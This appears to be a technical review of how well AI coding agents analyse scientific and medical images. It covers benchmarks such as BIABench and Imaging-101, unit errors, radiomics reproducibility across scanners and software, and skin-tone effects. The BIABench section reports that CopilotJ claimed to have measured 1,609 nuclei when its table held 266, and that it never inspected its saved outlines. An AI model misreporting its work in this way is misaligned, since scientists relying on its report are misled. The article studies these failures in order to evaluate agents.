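The code that Thyme writes may differ from the code that runs. A separate program corrects the indentation, fills in missing variables and adjusts any crop that extends beyond the image. If the model requested a crop from pixel 900 to pixel 1,300 in an image 1,000 pixels wide, the system would shrink it to a strip from 900 to 1,000. This prevents a crash but may hide the model's error in locating the object. A proper record of the run would have to include the corrected coordinates and the crop itself.

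Zhang and colleagues report gains on nearly 20 benchmarks. Some of the gains may come from the extra training, which included 10,000 difficult high-resolution images that they collected and labelled by hand. They also list three kinds of failure: answering complex problems without code, writing code that doesn't help, and cropping the wrong area.

Perception Programs, a related technique, turn the outputs of vision tools into text cues for a model. A person can read the cues, but as with Thyme's crops, the model still makes the final prediction and may ignore them.

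Evidence that models use the results of their code is mostly indirect. In the VisualCoding study, Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when it could run code for each question than when it answered directly. The gain suggests that code affected some answers, but it doesn't show which ones. Lyu and colleagues' experiment on school mathematics shows that running the code is useful, but it doesn't show whether a model would rely on a result it received.

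A direct test would change what the code returned, for example by swapping the crop for one from another part of the image, and count how often the final answer changed. Since answers can also vary by chance, the test needs a comparison:

dependence = share of answers that change after the swap − share that change when nothing is swapped

If 30 of 100 answers change after a swap and 10 of 100 change on an ordinary rerun, the dependence is 20 percentage points. The model still has the original image, so it may reach the right answer without the crop. The record would then contain a real crop and a correct answer, but the crop would not explain the answer.

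## Benchmarks of agents that analyse scientific images with code

Researchers test agents on images with known answers, because a complete record of a program's run doesn't show whether its answer is right. An agent here is a language model with software that lets it open files, run code and use other tools, so it can carry out a whole analysis. In a broad test on microscope images, agents handled routine two-dimensional tasks well but failed badly on some complex tasks, and their wrong results were hard to tell from their right ones.

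### Sixteen published studies as tests

*BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) contains 16 tasks rebuilt from published biology studies. Each agent receives a study's raw images and a request like one a biologist might write, such as to outline the nucleus and cytoplasm of every cell. It chooses its own method and has up to four hours. It may read general literature but not the original study.

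Earlier benchmarks covered smaller steps than BIABench, which tests everything from opening the raw files to reporting the result. Pan and colleagues cite one by Haase, Tischer and colleagues (2024), which used unit tests to check single functions that language models wrote for analysing biological images. A unit test runs a function on an input and compares its output with the expected one.

Every run gets two scores. The outcome score, from 0 to 1, compares the agent's files with the study's result. The measure depends on the task. It can be, for example, the overlap between two sets of outlines or the error in a count, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean 80% of the answers are right.

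For the process score, the model Claude Sonnet 5 reviews the saved code, logs and figures against 49 to 75 yes-or-no questions. One question is whether the agent separated the colour channels correctly. Critical items have a weight of 3, major items 2 and minor items 1:

process score = weight of items passed / weight of items the reviewer could decide

### Scores by agent and by task

Pan and colleagues first tested six agents with the same language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running each task three times. The first three agents in the table are general coding agents, and the others were built for biology.

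| Agent | Outcome, all tasks | 2D tasks, including time-lapse | 3D tasks | Process | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.79 | $4.75 |
| Codex | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.82 | $0.87 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.77 | $0.67 |
| Biomni | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.77 | $0.51 |
| Agentic-J | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.87 | $3.01 |
| CopilotJ | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.74 | $0.38 |

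The biology agents had no overall advantage, though some are meant to work alongside a person. Agentic-J, which Pan and colleagues helped to develop, had the highest process score but only the fifth-highest outcome score. A safety filter blocked Claude Code and Codex from a task on the virus that causes COVID-19, so their averages cover 15 tasks.

Differences between tasks were much larger. The best agents scored between 0.85 and 0.96 on counting cells, outlining cells and measuring how far a protein had moved into the nucleus. No agent scored above 0.19 on following the assembly of pores in the nuclear membrane in 3D over time. The best score on counting tiny droplets inside nuclei in 3D images was 0.05.

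Pan and colleagues then tested different language models with the same DeepSeek Harness software. The table shows the results for the strongest and the cheapest of these models.

| Task | Claude Opus 5 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Outline nuclei in stained tissue (2D) | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Track bacteria through 800 frames (2D, time-lapse) | 0.97 | 0.32 |
| Outline zebrafish cells (3D) | 0.84 | 0.69 |
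| Outline blood vessels in the brain (3D) | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Measure nuclear pore assembly (3D, time-lapse) | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Count droplets in nuclei (3D) | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Average of all 16 tasks | 0.65 | 0.52 |

Opus 5 did well on both the bacteria and the zebrafish, so an agent can succeed at a task with a time axis or a third dimension. The last two tasks require several steps that depend on one another. To count droplets, for example, an agent must first outline each nucleus in 3D. Newer models are now available, so the scores may be out of date.

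Better instructions did not solve the problem. An expert wrote a detailed protocol for each task that suggested a sequence of steps and gave hints about settings. With V4-Flash, the protocol raised the score for tracking bacteria from 0.32 to 0.94 but lowered the score for counting cells from 0.83 to 0.42. The average over all tasks rose by only 0.01.

The benchmark has no human scores. Pan and colleagues assume that experts could in theory score close to 1 on every task. But the reference for the droplet task comes from another program, PunctaTools, so some of the disagreement with it may reflect different rules for what counts as a droplet.

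### Three runs of the same task

For 40% of agent-task pairs, the best and worst scores from three identical runs differed by more than 0.2. Variation between runs accounted for six times as much of the spread in scores as the choice of agent did.

When Pan and colleagues counted only the best of the three runs for each task, five of the six agents scored within 0.04 of one another. When they counted only the worst, the gap was 0.18. The agents therefore differed mainly in how reliably they reached a good result. Reliability matters because a scientist with new images has no correct answers to check the runs against, and so can't pick the best one.

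The time an agent took was little help in choosing the best run. When three runs gave different scores, the longest run scored best in 20 of 70 cases, slightly fewer than the 23 expected by chance. Runs that scored below 0.1 took about twice as long as those that scored at least 0.5, but partly because the hardest tasks took longer.

### High process scores for wrong results

The process score was no better at predicting the outcome score. The correlation between the two was 0.29, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. It fell to 0.09 when runs that scored near zero were excluded.

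A cell biologist answered the same questions as the AI reviewer for 20 runs, and the two agreed on 87% of the items that both could decide. The biologist's process scores had a correlation of −0.03 with the outcomes, and five runs with outcomes below 0.1 received process scores between 0.74 and 0.82. Mistakes by the AI reviewer therefore don't explain the mismatch between process scores and outcomes.

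This is partly because of how the score adds up. In a review of 60 items with an average weight of 2, failing one critical item lowers the score by only 3/120, or 0.025, even if that mistake ruins the result. But giving the critical items more influence didn't help much, and a score based on them alone had a correlation of only 0.08 with the outcome. Most runs followed a reasonable method, and the items rarely covered the detail that went wrong.

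In one attempt at the droplet task, CopilotJ reported that it had measured 1,609 nuclei, but its table contained 266, compared with 2,062 in the reference. It had merged neighbouring nuclei. It also reported an average of 199 droplets per nucleus for one mutant protein and 94 for the normal protein, while the reference averages were 23 and 36. A biologist using CopilotJ's averages would have concluded that the mutation increases the number of droplets, whereas the reference shows a decrease. CopilotJ had saved a picture of its outlines for each of the 27 image stacks, but never inspected these pictures.

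Codex used a standard method and received a process score of 0.87. It ranked the three proteins correctly but found an average of 1.2 droplets per nucleus for the normal protein instead of 36. Its code accepted a droplet only if it was at least 15 brightness units above the background and contained at least 12 voxels, the 3D equivalent of pixels. These rules excluded the dense clusters that held most of the droplets. Codex set both thresholds once and never compared the results with the images.

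Counting the rows in CopilotJ's table would have exposed the first error. The second error is harder to find because the table was complete and the ranking was right, so someone would have had to look at the marked droplets on the original images.

### A units error in numbers

A mistake can be even less visible when the outlines are correct. Each pixel in BIABench's HeLa cell images is 0.645 micrometres (µm) wide. If a nucleus covers 500 pixels, then

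area = 500 × 0.645² = 208 µm²

If the code multiplies by 0.645 only once, it returns 322.5 µm², which is 55% too large. A circle of that area would be about 20 µm across instead of about 16 µm, so a reader might accept either result. Code that returned either one would also pass ScaFE's test for working code.

| Check | What happens | Catches the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Run the program again | Returns 322.5 again | No |
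| Draw the mask on the image | The outline is correct | No |
| Compare the mask with one drawn by hand | The overlap is high | No |
| Measure a drawn 20 by 20 square, with pixel width set to 1 | Returns 400, as it should | No |
| Measure the same square, with pixel width set to 0.5 µm | Returns 200 µm² instead of 100 | Yes |
| Measure the same nucleus in an image with 0.275 µm pixels | Returns about 756 µm² instead of 208 | Yes |
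| Compare with an area measured independently in µm² | The program's value is 55% higher | Yes |

The test with a pixel width of 1 misses the error because 1 squared is 1. Accuracy may not reveal it either, because if every image has the same pixel width, all the areas are too large by the same factor, and a decision tree trained on them will learn a higher threshold. Solidity is a ratio, so the error would not change it.

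BIABench's outcome score would miss this error in at least one task. The zebrafish task requires a table of cell measurements as well as outlines, but the score covers only the outlines. The process review includes a check that units are correct, so it could catch the error if the reviewer checked the calculation as well as the column heading.

Code can introduce errors in brightness that a person would probably notice by looking at the image. A 16-bit image stores values from 0 to 65,535, while an 8-bit image stores values from 0 to 255. If code uses NumPy, a common Python library, to convert 16-bit whole numbers directly to 8-bit ones, each value becomes its remainder after division by 256. A pixel of 200 stays at 200, but a pixel of 300 becomes 44, so dark patches can appear in the brightest areas.

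Saturation is a less obvious problem. When a pixel reaches the camera's maximum, its true brightness could be anything above that value, so including it can make an average too low. Of the 17 runs for which the cell biologist's review could clearly tell, 16 had not checked for saturated pixels before measuring. The review also assessed whether eight runs had excluded these pixels from average brightness, and none had.

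### Skipped conversions from raw sensor values

The units error comes from a badly performed conversion. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Imaging-101*, found that language models often leave out a necessary conversion altogether. Their 57 tasks involve computational imaging, which recovers an image from measurements that aren't yet a picture, such as the radio signals from an MRI scanner. The general problem is

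measurements = A(image) + noise

where A describes the physics of the instrument. A program has to prepare the measurements, model A and then work backwards to the image.

Seven language models first wrote a plan for each task, and two experts judged each part of the plan without knowing which model had written it. On average, the models chose a suitable method for working backwards in 88.5% of the plans, described the physics correctly in 76.4%, and prepared the measurements correctly in only 67.9%.

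One task reconstructs an object hidden around a corner from laser light that bounces off a wall. The sensor records intensity, which falls with the fourth power of distance, but the reconstruction method needs a wave amplitude, which falls in direct proportion to distance. The conversion is

amplitude = √(intensity × time²)

If one point is twice as far away as another, its light takes twice as long to arrive and is 1/16 as intense. The conversion gives the correct relative amplitude, √(4/16), or one half. Without the conversion, the program uses 1/16, making the farther point eight times too faint relative to the nearer one. None of the seven plans included both the time factor and the square root, though code without them still runs and produces a plausible picture.

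Chen and colleagues also tested individual functions, giving the models a correct plan and the tests that each function had to pass. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 86% of about 1,440 functions, but it got every function right in 13 of the 57 tasks (23%). Tasks have about 25 functions on average, so if failures were spread randomly, only 2% or 3% of tasks would have none. The failures must therefore have been concentrated in certain tasks.

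The most common cause, at 42.1% of failures, was using a different sign, scale, axis order or normalisation from the reference code. Some of these differences may have been harmless, because certain tests required agreement to within one part in ten billion. Other differences were real errors. In one MRI task, every model left out the correction for uneven sensitivity across the scanner's receiver coils, which made some parts of the image too dark and others too bright. The output had the right shape and passed the general checks, and only a comparison with reference values revealed the error.

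Repeating the MRI task would not have helped, because Claude Opus 4.6 made the same mistake in 47 of 50 independent runs. At that rate, three runs would all share the error 83% of the time, and a majority vote among them would be wrong 99% of the time. In BIABench, a scientist can at least tell from disagreement between runs that some results are wrong, but in the MRI task most sets of three runs would agree on the wrong method.

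When the models had to complete whole tasks, they succeeded on 7.0% to 29.8% of them. Claude Code, which had fewer restrictions on running code and installing software, completed 56.1%. To pass, an image had to score within 10% of the reference reconstruction on two measures of similarity. A constant change in brightness does not affect either measure, so an image with the wrong overall scale could still pass.

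### Checks while the code is being written

Testing during development can remove many faults before anyone uses the program. *AutoMedImg*, the system in *Towards Fully Automated Medical Imaging Code Generation via Validation-Based Context Engineering*, checks its description of the images and its plan before it writes any code. It then runs 30 to 40 tests on each part of the code and tests the assembled program. The finished programs train neural networks to outline organs or classify images, so they don't produce explicit measurements, but the study shows which faults each kind of check prevents.

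Zhao, Sun and colleagues, who built the system, removed one component at a time and counted how often a person had to intervene. Without the tests that run each part of the code, the average rose by 3.5 interventions per task and performance fell by 4.5%. Without the library of medical imaging knowledge, the average rose by only 0.33 interventions per task, but performance fell by 13.7%. The tests mainly kept the code working, while the medical knowledge had more effect on whether its results were correct.

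Another tested model, GPT-oss, resized CT scans without accounting for the distance between slices, which distorted the sizes of the organs. This distance can vary between scans, so a program should first convert them to a common spacing in millimetres. The resulting outlines had a Dice score of 0.0067, meaning they barely overlapped with the correct ones. The output could still pass a test of its dimensions, but comparing it with a few labelled scans would reveal the problem immediately.

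*ReX-MLE* (Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar, 2025) also found that agents lacked the specialist knowledge needed for medical imaging challenges. The agents could find relevant methods in published work but couldn't judge when to use them. This may be why BIABench's detailed instructions helped so little on average. AutoMedImg, by contrast, also checks whether a plan follows the advice.

AutoMedImg needed no human help on any of its six datasets. However, Zhao and colleagues ran each configuration three times and reported only the best result, so the study doesn't show how much a hospital could rely on a single run.

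### Agents against expert code

The most favourable results come from a narrower task in which the agent can measure its own progress. In *Simple Agents Outperform Experts in Biomedical Imaging Workflow Optimization*, Wang, Horstmann and colleagues (2025) used three existing neural networks without changing them. GPT-4.1 wrote code to prepare the images for each network and clean up its output. After each attempt, GPT-4.1 received a score on 25 to 100 labelled images. The researchers compared its code with code from the experts who had developed each tool.

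| Tool and task | Test images | Expert code | Agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris: find fluorescent spots (F1) | 94 | 0.841 | 0.867 |
| Cellpose: outline cells (average precision) | 807 | 0.402 | 0.409 |
| MedSAM: outline skin lesions (sum of two scores, maximum 2) | 25 | 0.820 | 0.971 |

The agent's code scored higher on all three tasks after one or two days of computing. The experts had revised Cellpose's preparation code and network over more than three years, according to the paper's 2026 supplement. The maintainers of one production tool have since added agent-written functions to its official code.

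The comparison favours the agent in two ways. First, the experts' code came from tools meant for many kinds of images, while the agent adapted its code to one dataset. Second, Wang and colleagues picked the 15 best programs on the labelled development images and reported whichever scored highest on the test images. If all 15 were as good as the expert code and their scores varied independently, the best of them would beat it 15 times out of 16. Similar programs make similar mistakes, so the real advantage from this selection is smaller, but it could account for the agent's lead of 0.007 for Cellpose. The gain for MedSAM is harder to explain this way, though its test set had only 25 images.

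Even with the labelled images, GPT-4.1 missed some good settings. For Polaris, it repeatedly chose poor values for the minimum brightness of a counted spot, much as Codex did with the droplets. Correcting that value by hand raised the score sharply. Including the experts' clean-up function in the prompt also raised the agent's score, from 0.867 to 0.929. But the same kind of help lowered the MedSAM score from 0.971 to 0.888, perhaps because it discouraged GPT-4.1 from trying different approaches.

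## Tests under changed cameras, new places and unusual cases

A brightness threshold that suits one set of images can fail when the camera or the lighting changes. The best evidence comes from medical scans, where researchers have computed fixed measurements for more than a decade. They found that the same code can return almost identical numbers on repeat scans from one machine but very different numbers on scans from another.

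### A threshold in dimmer light

Suppose a program keeps every pixel brighter than 120. A pale scar has a centre of 5,000 pixels at 180 and a rim of 3,000 pixels at 140, and the skin around it is at 100. If the next photograph is 20% darker, the rim falls to 112 and drops out of the mask.

| | Original photograph | 20% darker, same threshold | 20% darker, correct mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels in the mask | 8,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 |
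| Average brightness of the mask | 165 | 144 | 132 |
| Average brightness ÷ skin brightness | 1.65 | 1.80 | 1.65 |

The scar hasn't changed, but the program now reports that it is 37.5% smaller and stands out more from the skin. Dividing by the skin's brightness doesn't correct the last row, because the program has already left the rim out of the mask. It also computes the perimeter, solidity and texture from this wrong mask. Making the photograph 25% brighter causes the opposite error, because the skin's brightness rises from 100 to 125 and the mask spreads across it.

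### What a reference region repairs

The program could instead keep pixels that are more than 1.2 times as bright as nearby healthy skin.

| Change | Rim ÷ reference | Rim stays in the mask? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 140 / 100 = 1.40 | Yes |
| Whole photograph 20% darker | 112 / 80 = 1.40 | Yes |
| Shadow on the scar only | 112 / 100 = 1.12 | No |
| Brightness doubled, but the camera's maximum is 255 | 255 / 200 = 1.28 | Yes, but the ratio is wrong |
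| Reference region lies on another scar | 140 / 140 = 1.00 | No |

Comparing the scar with the reference corrects for a change that affects both equally, but it can't restore detail that the camera didn't record. When the brightness doubles, for example, the centre and the rim both reach 255 and become indistinguishable.

Blur can also raise the scar program's redness value, because the formula divides the colour difference by the standard deviation of the nearby skin. If blur halves that standard deviation from 3 to 1.5 without changing the average colours, redness doubles from 3 to 6.

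The colour of the light matters too. *Feasibility of smartphone colorimetry of the face as an anaemia screening tool* describes an erythema index, a measure of redness:

erythema index = log(red) − log(green)

Halving both the red and green values leaves the redness index unchanged. But if a different lamp lowers the green value from 100 to 80 while red stays at 150, the index rises from 0.18 to 0.27 (using base-10 logarithms). The researchers therefore adjusted each photograph for the ambient light before calculating redness.

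A reference region can also make a rule depend on skin tone. *Incorporating Colour Information for Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Melanoma from Dermoscopy Images* describes a rule in which a pixel is dark if its brightness is below 0.13 times that of the surrounding skin. Pigment with a brightness of 20 would count as dark on skin of brightness 200, where the ratio is 0.10, but not on skin of brightness 80, where the ratio is 0.25.

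### Different software, different numbers

Radiomics software computes many fixed features from medical scans, usually to describe tumours, by applying written formulas to a mask, as a feature program does. *The Image Biomarker Standardization Initiative* (Zwanenburg, Vallières and colleagues, 2020) tested whether 25 research teams' programs gave the same results. The first test used an artificial 80-voxel image with a ready-made mask, so neither a scanner nor an outlining method could cause differences.

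For 77% of the features in the first round, fewer than three teams agreed on the most common value. The same was true of 65% in a second test, on a CT scan of a lung tumour. Some programs differed in how they resampled the image or represented the edge of the mask, while others used the same name for different quantities.

The teams compared results about every four weeks and corrected their definitions and software. By March 2019, two and a half years after the first results, they had agreed on reference values for 169 of 174 basic features. In scans of 51 other patients, the corrected programs reproduced nearly all of these features closely.

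Developers can now run their own software on the artificial image and investigate any value that differs from the reference. *A Stability Atlas for IBSI Radiomics Features Using Synthetic Digital Phantoms* (Yamamoto, 2026) reports that an independently written program matched all 482 published values for that image. Developers could test code from a language model the same way. But the reference values cover features of greyscale scans, so a scar program's redness formula would need a separate set.

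Whybra, Zwanenburg and colleagues (2024) extended the initiative to filters, which emphasise edges or other patterns before a program measures them. They standardised eight types of filter, and 458 of 486 features then agreed well between teams. Their examples of faulty filters include one with its directions swapped and one set to 2 voxels instead of 2 millimetres. If each voxel is 3 millimetres wide, the second filter is three times too large.

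Software packages that follow the standard can still differ. *Evaluating feature extraction reproducibility across image biomarker standardization initiative‐compliant radiomics platforms* (Shin, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) compared three compliant packages and found that only 64 of 215 features were available in all of them. Two packages subtracted 3 when calculating kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, and the third did not, so a normal distribution has a kurtosis of 0 in the first two and 3 in the third. A decision tree that splits on kurtosis at 1.5 would therefore take a different branch for such a distribution if the software changed.

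Shin and colleagues report correlations above 0.999 between the packages. But each correlation is computed over all 64 features together, and the features' values differ so much in size that a discrepancy of 3 in one feature hardly changes the correlation.

More complicated features seem to vary more between programs. *Assessing the multi-software robustness of radiomic biomarkers* (Fusco, Festa and colleagues, 2026) compared three tools on the same 97 tumour masks. The tools agreed closely on average intensity but not on several complex texture features. Two of them agreed especially well, but both used the same underlying library. The study also rescaled each tool's results before comparing them, which would hide a constant difference such as the missing 3.

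### The same code on another scanner

In *Robustness of radiomics among photon-counting detector CT and dual-energy CT systems*, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2024) changed the scanner but kept the object, the regions and the software the same. They scanned 28 materials, including blocks of wood and containers of rice, sand and cat litter, on five CT systems. Each system scanned them twice at each of three radiation doses.

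They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is roughly

ICC = variation between materials / total variation

A feature's ICC is near 1 when the feature mostly reflects differences between the materials, and near 0 when other differences, such as the choice of scanner, dominate.

| What changed | Result for 93 features |
|---|---|
| Nothing, a repeat scan minutes later | 97.1% repeatable |
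| Radiation dose on the same scanner | Average ICC 0.945 |
| Scanner, at the same dose | Average ICC 0.157, with none above 0.90 |

A hospital that tested the software only by repeating scans on its own scanner would have found it very reliable. The phantom test excluded shape features, and the phantom's contents were not human tissue, so the figures may differ for tumours. Two of the five scanners agreed better with each other than the rest did, with an average ICC of about 0.5.

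Repeat scans of patients can vary much more than repeat scans of rice. *Understanding Sources of Variation to Improve the Reproducibility of Radiomics* (Zhao, 2021) describes a comparison in which 446 of 542 features agreed well between two lung cancer scans taken within 15 minutes on one scanner. Only 9 of the 542 agreed well for rectal cancer, where the scans were 5 to 19 days apart, may have used different settings and contained more noise.

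Newer studies have found similar problems with other types of scan. *Effect of magnetic field strength and segmentation variability on the reproducibility* compared heart scans from two strengths of MRI scanner. Of 1,022 features, none had excellent agreement, 7% had good agreement and 53% had poor. The researchers had already excluded another feature because it returned the same value for every scan. *Impact of dose reduction and multi‐parametric harmonization on multi‐organ radiomics robustness* tested whole-body PET scans at different doses and found good agreement for 35 of 107 features in at least one part of the body, with the plain average the most widely stable.

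These results favour simple averages over elaborate texture measurements when either would work. They also show why checking the mask isn't enough. *Why Radiomics Rarely Reaches the Clinic* (Pozzi, D'Argenzio and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 481 studies that found image acquisition caused more variation in features than outlining did.

Unstable measurements can make a classifier less accurate. Pozzi and colleagues describe a model that predicts where head and neck cancer will return. Its balanced accuracy fell from 84.5% to 70% on an independent group of patients, then rose to 78% after the decision threshold was adjusted. Statistical methods can also reduce differences between hospitals, but not remove them.

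Pozzi and colleagues report that almost no classifiers based on handcrafted radiomic features are in routine clinical use. By the end of 2025, US regulators had authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled radiology devices, including deep-learning systems for finding, prioritising and measuring abnormalities. These devices and radiomic models mostly do different jobs, since radiomic models are usually built to predict how a disease will develop. Pozzi and colleagues blame small studies and leaks between training and test data, as well as unstable features, for the lack of clinical use.

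Photographs may vary even more than CT scans, because patients and doctors take them with phones in ordinary rooms. But ScaFE was 81% accurate on images from hospitals that had supplied no development images. A classifier can tolerate some variation in its measurements, especially if its training photographs came from several cameras.

### Redness on different skin tones

A rule based on redness can fail on some patients even in perfect light. Aoki, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Erythema and Skin Tone Variation in Cutaneous Rashes*, note that inflammation on darker skin may look violet, grey or brown instead of red. Severity scores based on visible redness can therefore understate disease in these patients, according to *Diagnostic Disparities in Erythema Visibility*. A program that uses the same scoring method could repeat the error.

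Aoki and colleagues measured the rashes of 44 patients with a colour meter. On unaffected skin, the device's erythema (redness) index tended to rise with melanin (correlation 0.52). A fixed cut-off for redness could therefore classify some healthy dark skin as inflamed.

Comparing the rash with the patient's own skin helped, but not in every case. On the a* scale, which the scar program also uses, the rash was on average 5.6 points redder than the inner arm, with a standard deviation of 6.5. If the differences followed a normal distribution, the rash would have been less red than the arm in about 20% of patients. Skin next to the rash might have been a better reference than the arm. The study included only one patient with the darkest of the six skin types, which is too few to judge how well the comparison works for that group.

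Even estimating skin tone from a photograph is difficult. Many researchers use the individual typology angle:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*)

Skin with L* = 60 and b* = 15 has an angle of 34°, which counts as "intermediate". With 20% less light, L* falls to about 54.6 and b* to 13.9, so the angle drops to 18° and the same skin counts as "tan". *TrustSkin* (2025) reports that the angle often misclassifies medium and dark skin. It proposes using hue as well, but acknowledges that its own thresholds may need adjusting for other image collections.

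Colour rules for finding skin have a mixed record. *Enhanced skin colour classifier using RGB Ratio model* (2012) found that earlier rules missed some dark or shadowed skin and accepted yellowish objects. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) had more encouraging results when it separated brightness from two colour values, Cr (red) and Cb (blue), in 1,204 photographs of faces. The colour values were similar for light and dark skin, and nearly all the variation was in brightness. However, the photographs had favourable lighting.

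That paper's rule also appears to swap the names Cr and Cb. It defines skin as Cr from 90 to 115 and Cb from 140 to 195. Under the usual definitions, a skin-coloured pixel with red 200, green 150 and blue 120 has a Cr of about 155 and a Cb of about 105. Code that follows the printed rule would reject this pixel without raising an error.

Little direct evidence exists yet on how skin tone affects mask accuracy. *Exploring the Impact of Skin Color on Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2026) notes that nobody had yet measured this relationship pixel by pixel, and aims to test both skin tone and the contrast between lesion and skin. *Skin Assessment Strategies for Identification of Pressure Injuries in Dark-Skin-Tone Patients*, a 2026 review, describes one colour-based method for outlining wounds as independent of skin tone, but the study behind that description had only 32 images. The review also found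 no report of measures to ensure equal performance across skin tones. For scars, the main paper on the July trial does not report accuracy by skin tone.

### Photographs that the program was not written for

Changes in lighting affect photographs that a program was written to handle. Other photographs violate its basic assumptions, for example that the image shows one scar with healthy skin beside it.

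| Photograph | What a scar program might do | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate scars | Measure them as one shape | Count the separate regions |
| Hair across the scar | Split the mask or lengthen its perimeter | Look for thin dark lines |
| Tattoo beside the scar | Use ink as the reference skin | Measure how much the reference colour varies |
| Dressing beside the scar | Use cloth as the reference skin | Test for colours that skin can't have |
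| Scar fills the frame | Use the edge of the scar as healthy skin | Require a minimum area of healthy skin |
| Skin tumour | Label it as one of the two kinds of scar | Ask a person or use a separate detector |

Two round scars of 4,000 pixels each could have a shared convex hull of 14,000 pixels. Their combined solidity would be 8,000 / 14,000, or 0.57, although each scar alone has a solidity close to 1. A tree that tests whether solidity is below 0.85 would treat the pair as one very irregular scar.

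The formulas return a number whatever the pixels show. *Revisiting Skin Tone Fairness in Dermatological Lesion Classification* (2023) points out that the typology angle can be calculated for any colour but is meaningful only for skin. A white dressing with L* = 95 and b* = 2 has an angle of 87°, so a program would record it as very light skin.

The classifier doesn't catch the error either. A decision tree that splits at 0.85 sends an impossible solidity of 7 down the same branch as 0.90, and a random forest always outputs one of its known classes. ScaFE may discourage programs from reporting a problem, because it requires each program to return a fixed-length list of finite numbers for every valid image. A developer would need to add a separate output for "cannot measure".

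For the July trial, Wang and Ye excluded photographs with a hidden lesion or a postoperative dressing, so their 81% accuracy doesn't cover those cases.

A check meant to exclude dressings by rejecting unusual skin colours might also reject dark skin. *An Application for Skin Macules Characterization Based on a 3-Stage Image-Processing Algorithm* instead sets its colour limits from each image's histogram, so they adjust to the patient's skin, although a large tattoo can also shift them. It also removes the background, because a logo on a bed sheet could otherwise end up in the mask.

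Checks on the mask can't identify a condition that the feature list doesn't cover. For example, a tumour may have the size, colour and solidity of an ordinary scar.

### When the program should not answer

A range check compares each measurement with the values in the development photographs. Suppose the program flags anything outside the central 99% for any of 15 features. If the features were independent, it would flag

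1 − 0.99¹⁵ = 14%

of ordinary photographs. Wider limits would cause fewer false alarms but miss more faults.

Abstention means giving no diagnosis when a check fails. Suppose a program would classify 810 of 1,000 photographs correctly, but abstains on 200, including 120 it would have classified correctly. It gets 690 of the remaining 800 right, so its accuracy on the cases it answers rises from 81% to 86%, but someone still has to diagnose the other 200 patients.

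| Who answers the 200 refused cases | Correct out of 200 | Correct out of 1,000 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program, without abstaining | 120 | 810 | Unreliable answers with no warning |
| A specialist who is right 90% of the time | 180 | 870 | 200 reviews and a wait for the patients |
| A neural network that is right 66% of the time | 132 | 822 | No measurements behind 200 answers |

These numbers are only an illustration, but they show that a backup helps only if it is more accurate on the refused cases than the program would have been. A network's average accuracy on ordinary photographs doesn't establish this, since the same shadow may cause errors in both systems.

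Wang and Ye suggest that their system could help when a scar specialist isn't immediately available. Refusing a photograph would cause the longest delay in those cases, because the patient would have to wait for a specialist. If the program refused more photographs of dark skin, patients with dark skin would wait longer. A hospital should therefore record both refusals and errors by skin tone.

Another option is the mixed design described earlier, in which a neural network draws the mask and formulas carry out the remaining steps. This design would handle hair or shadows better if the network's training data included them. It would not help when the reference region is missing, and it would need labelled masks and more computing power.

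### How neural networks compare

Neural networks also fail when conditions change. *Fitzpatrick Thresholding for Skin Image Segmentation* (2025) describes early networks that were trained almost entirely on images of light skin. They matched dermatologists on light skin but did worse on darker skin. The paper proposes a separate decision threshold for each skin type, which requires knowing the patient's skin type and having enough labelled images of each type.

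The problem doesn't appear in every study. *Estimating Skin Tone and Effects on Classification Performance in Dermatology Datasets* (2019) found no clear trend in a network's accuracy across skin tones in two image collections.

The direct comparisons in the scar trial and DiSciPLE don't consistently favour either approach. But networks have an advantage when developers can collect or simulate the new conditions. For example, a developer can train a network on thousands of randomly darkened photographs without writing a rule for brightness. A feature program's classifier can also learn from darkened photographs, but it can't recover a rim that the mask left out.

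Feature programs make the source of a failure easier to find. In the threshold example, a saved record would show that the skin's brightness fell from 100 to 80 and the mask shrank from 8,000 pixels to 5,000. Testing a network on a darkened photograph would show only whether its diagnosis changed.

A hospital can also look for changes before they affect a diagnosis. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* recommends using radiomics for narrow tasks, with a fixed imaging protocol and continuing quality control. For scar photographs, staff could photograph the same colour chart every week and after each change of phone or software. If the chart's measured redness shifted, they would know to check the camera before trusting the scar measurements.
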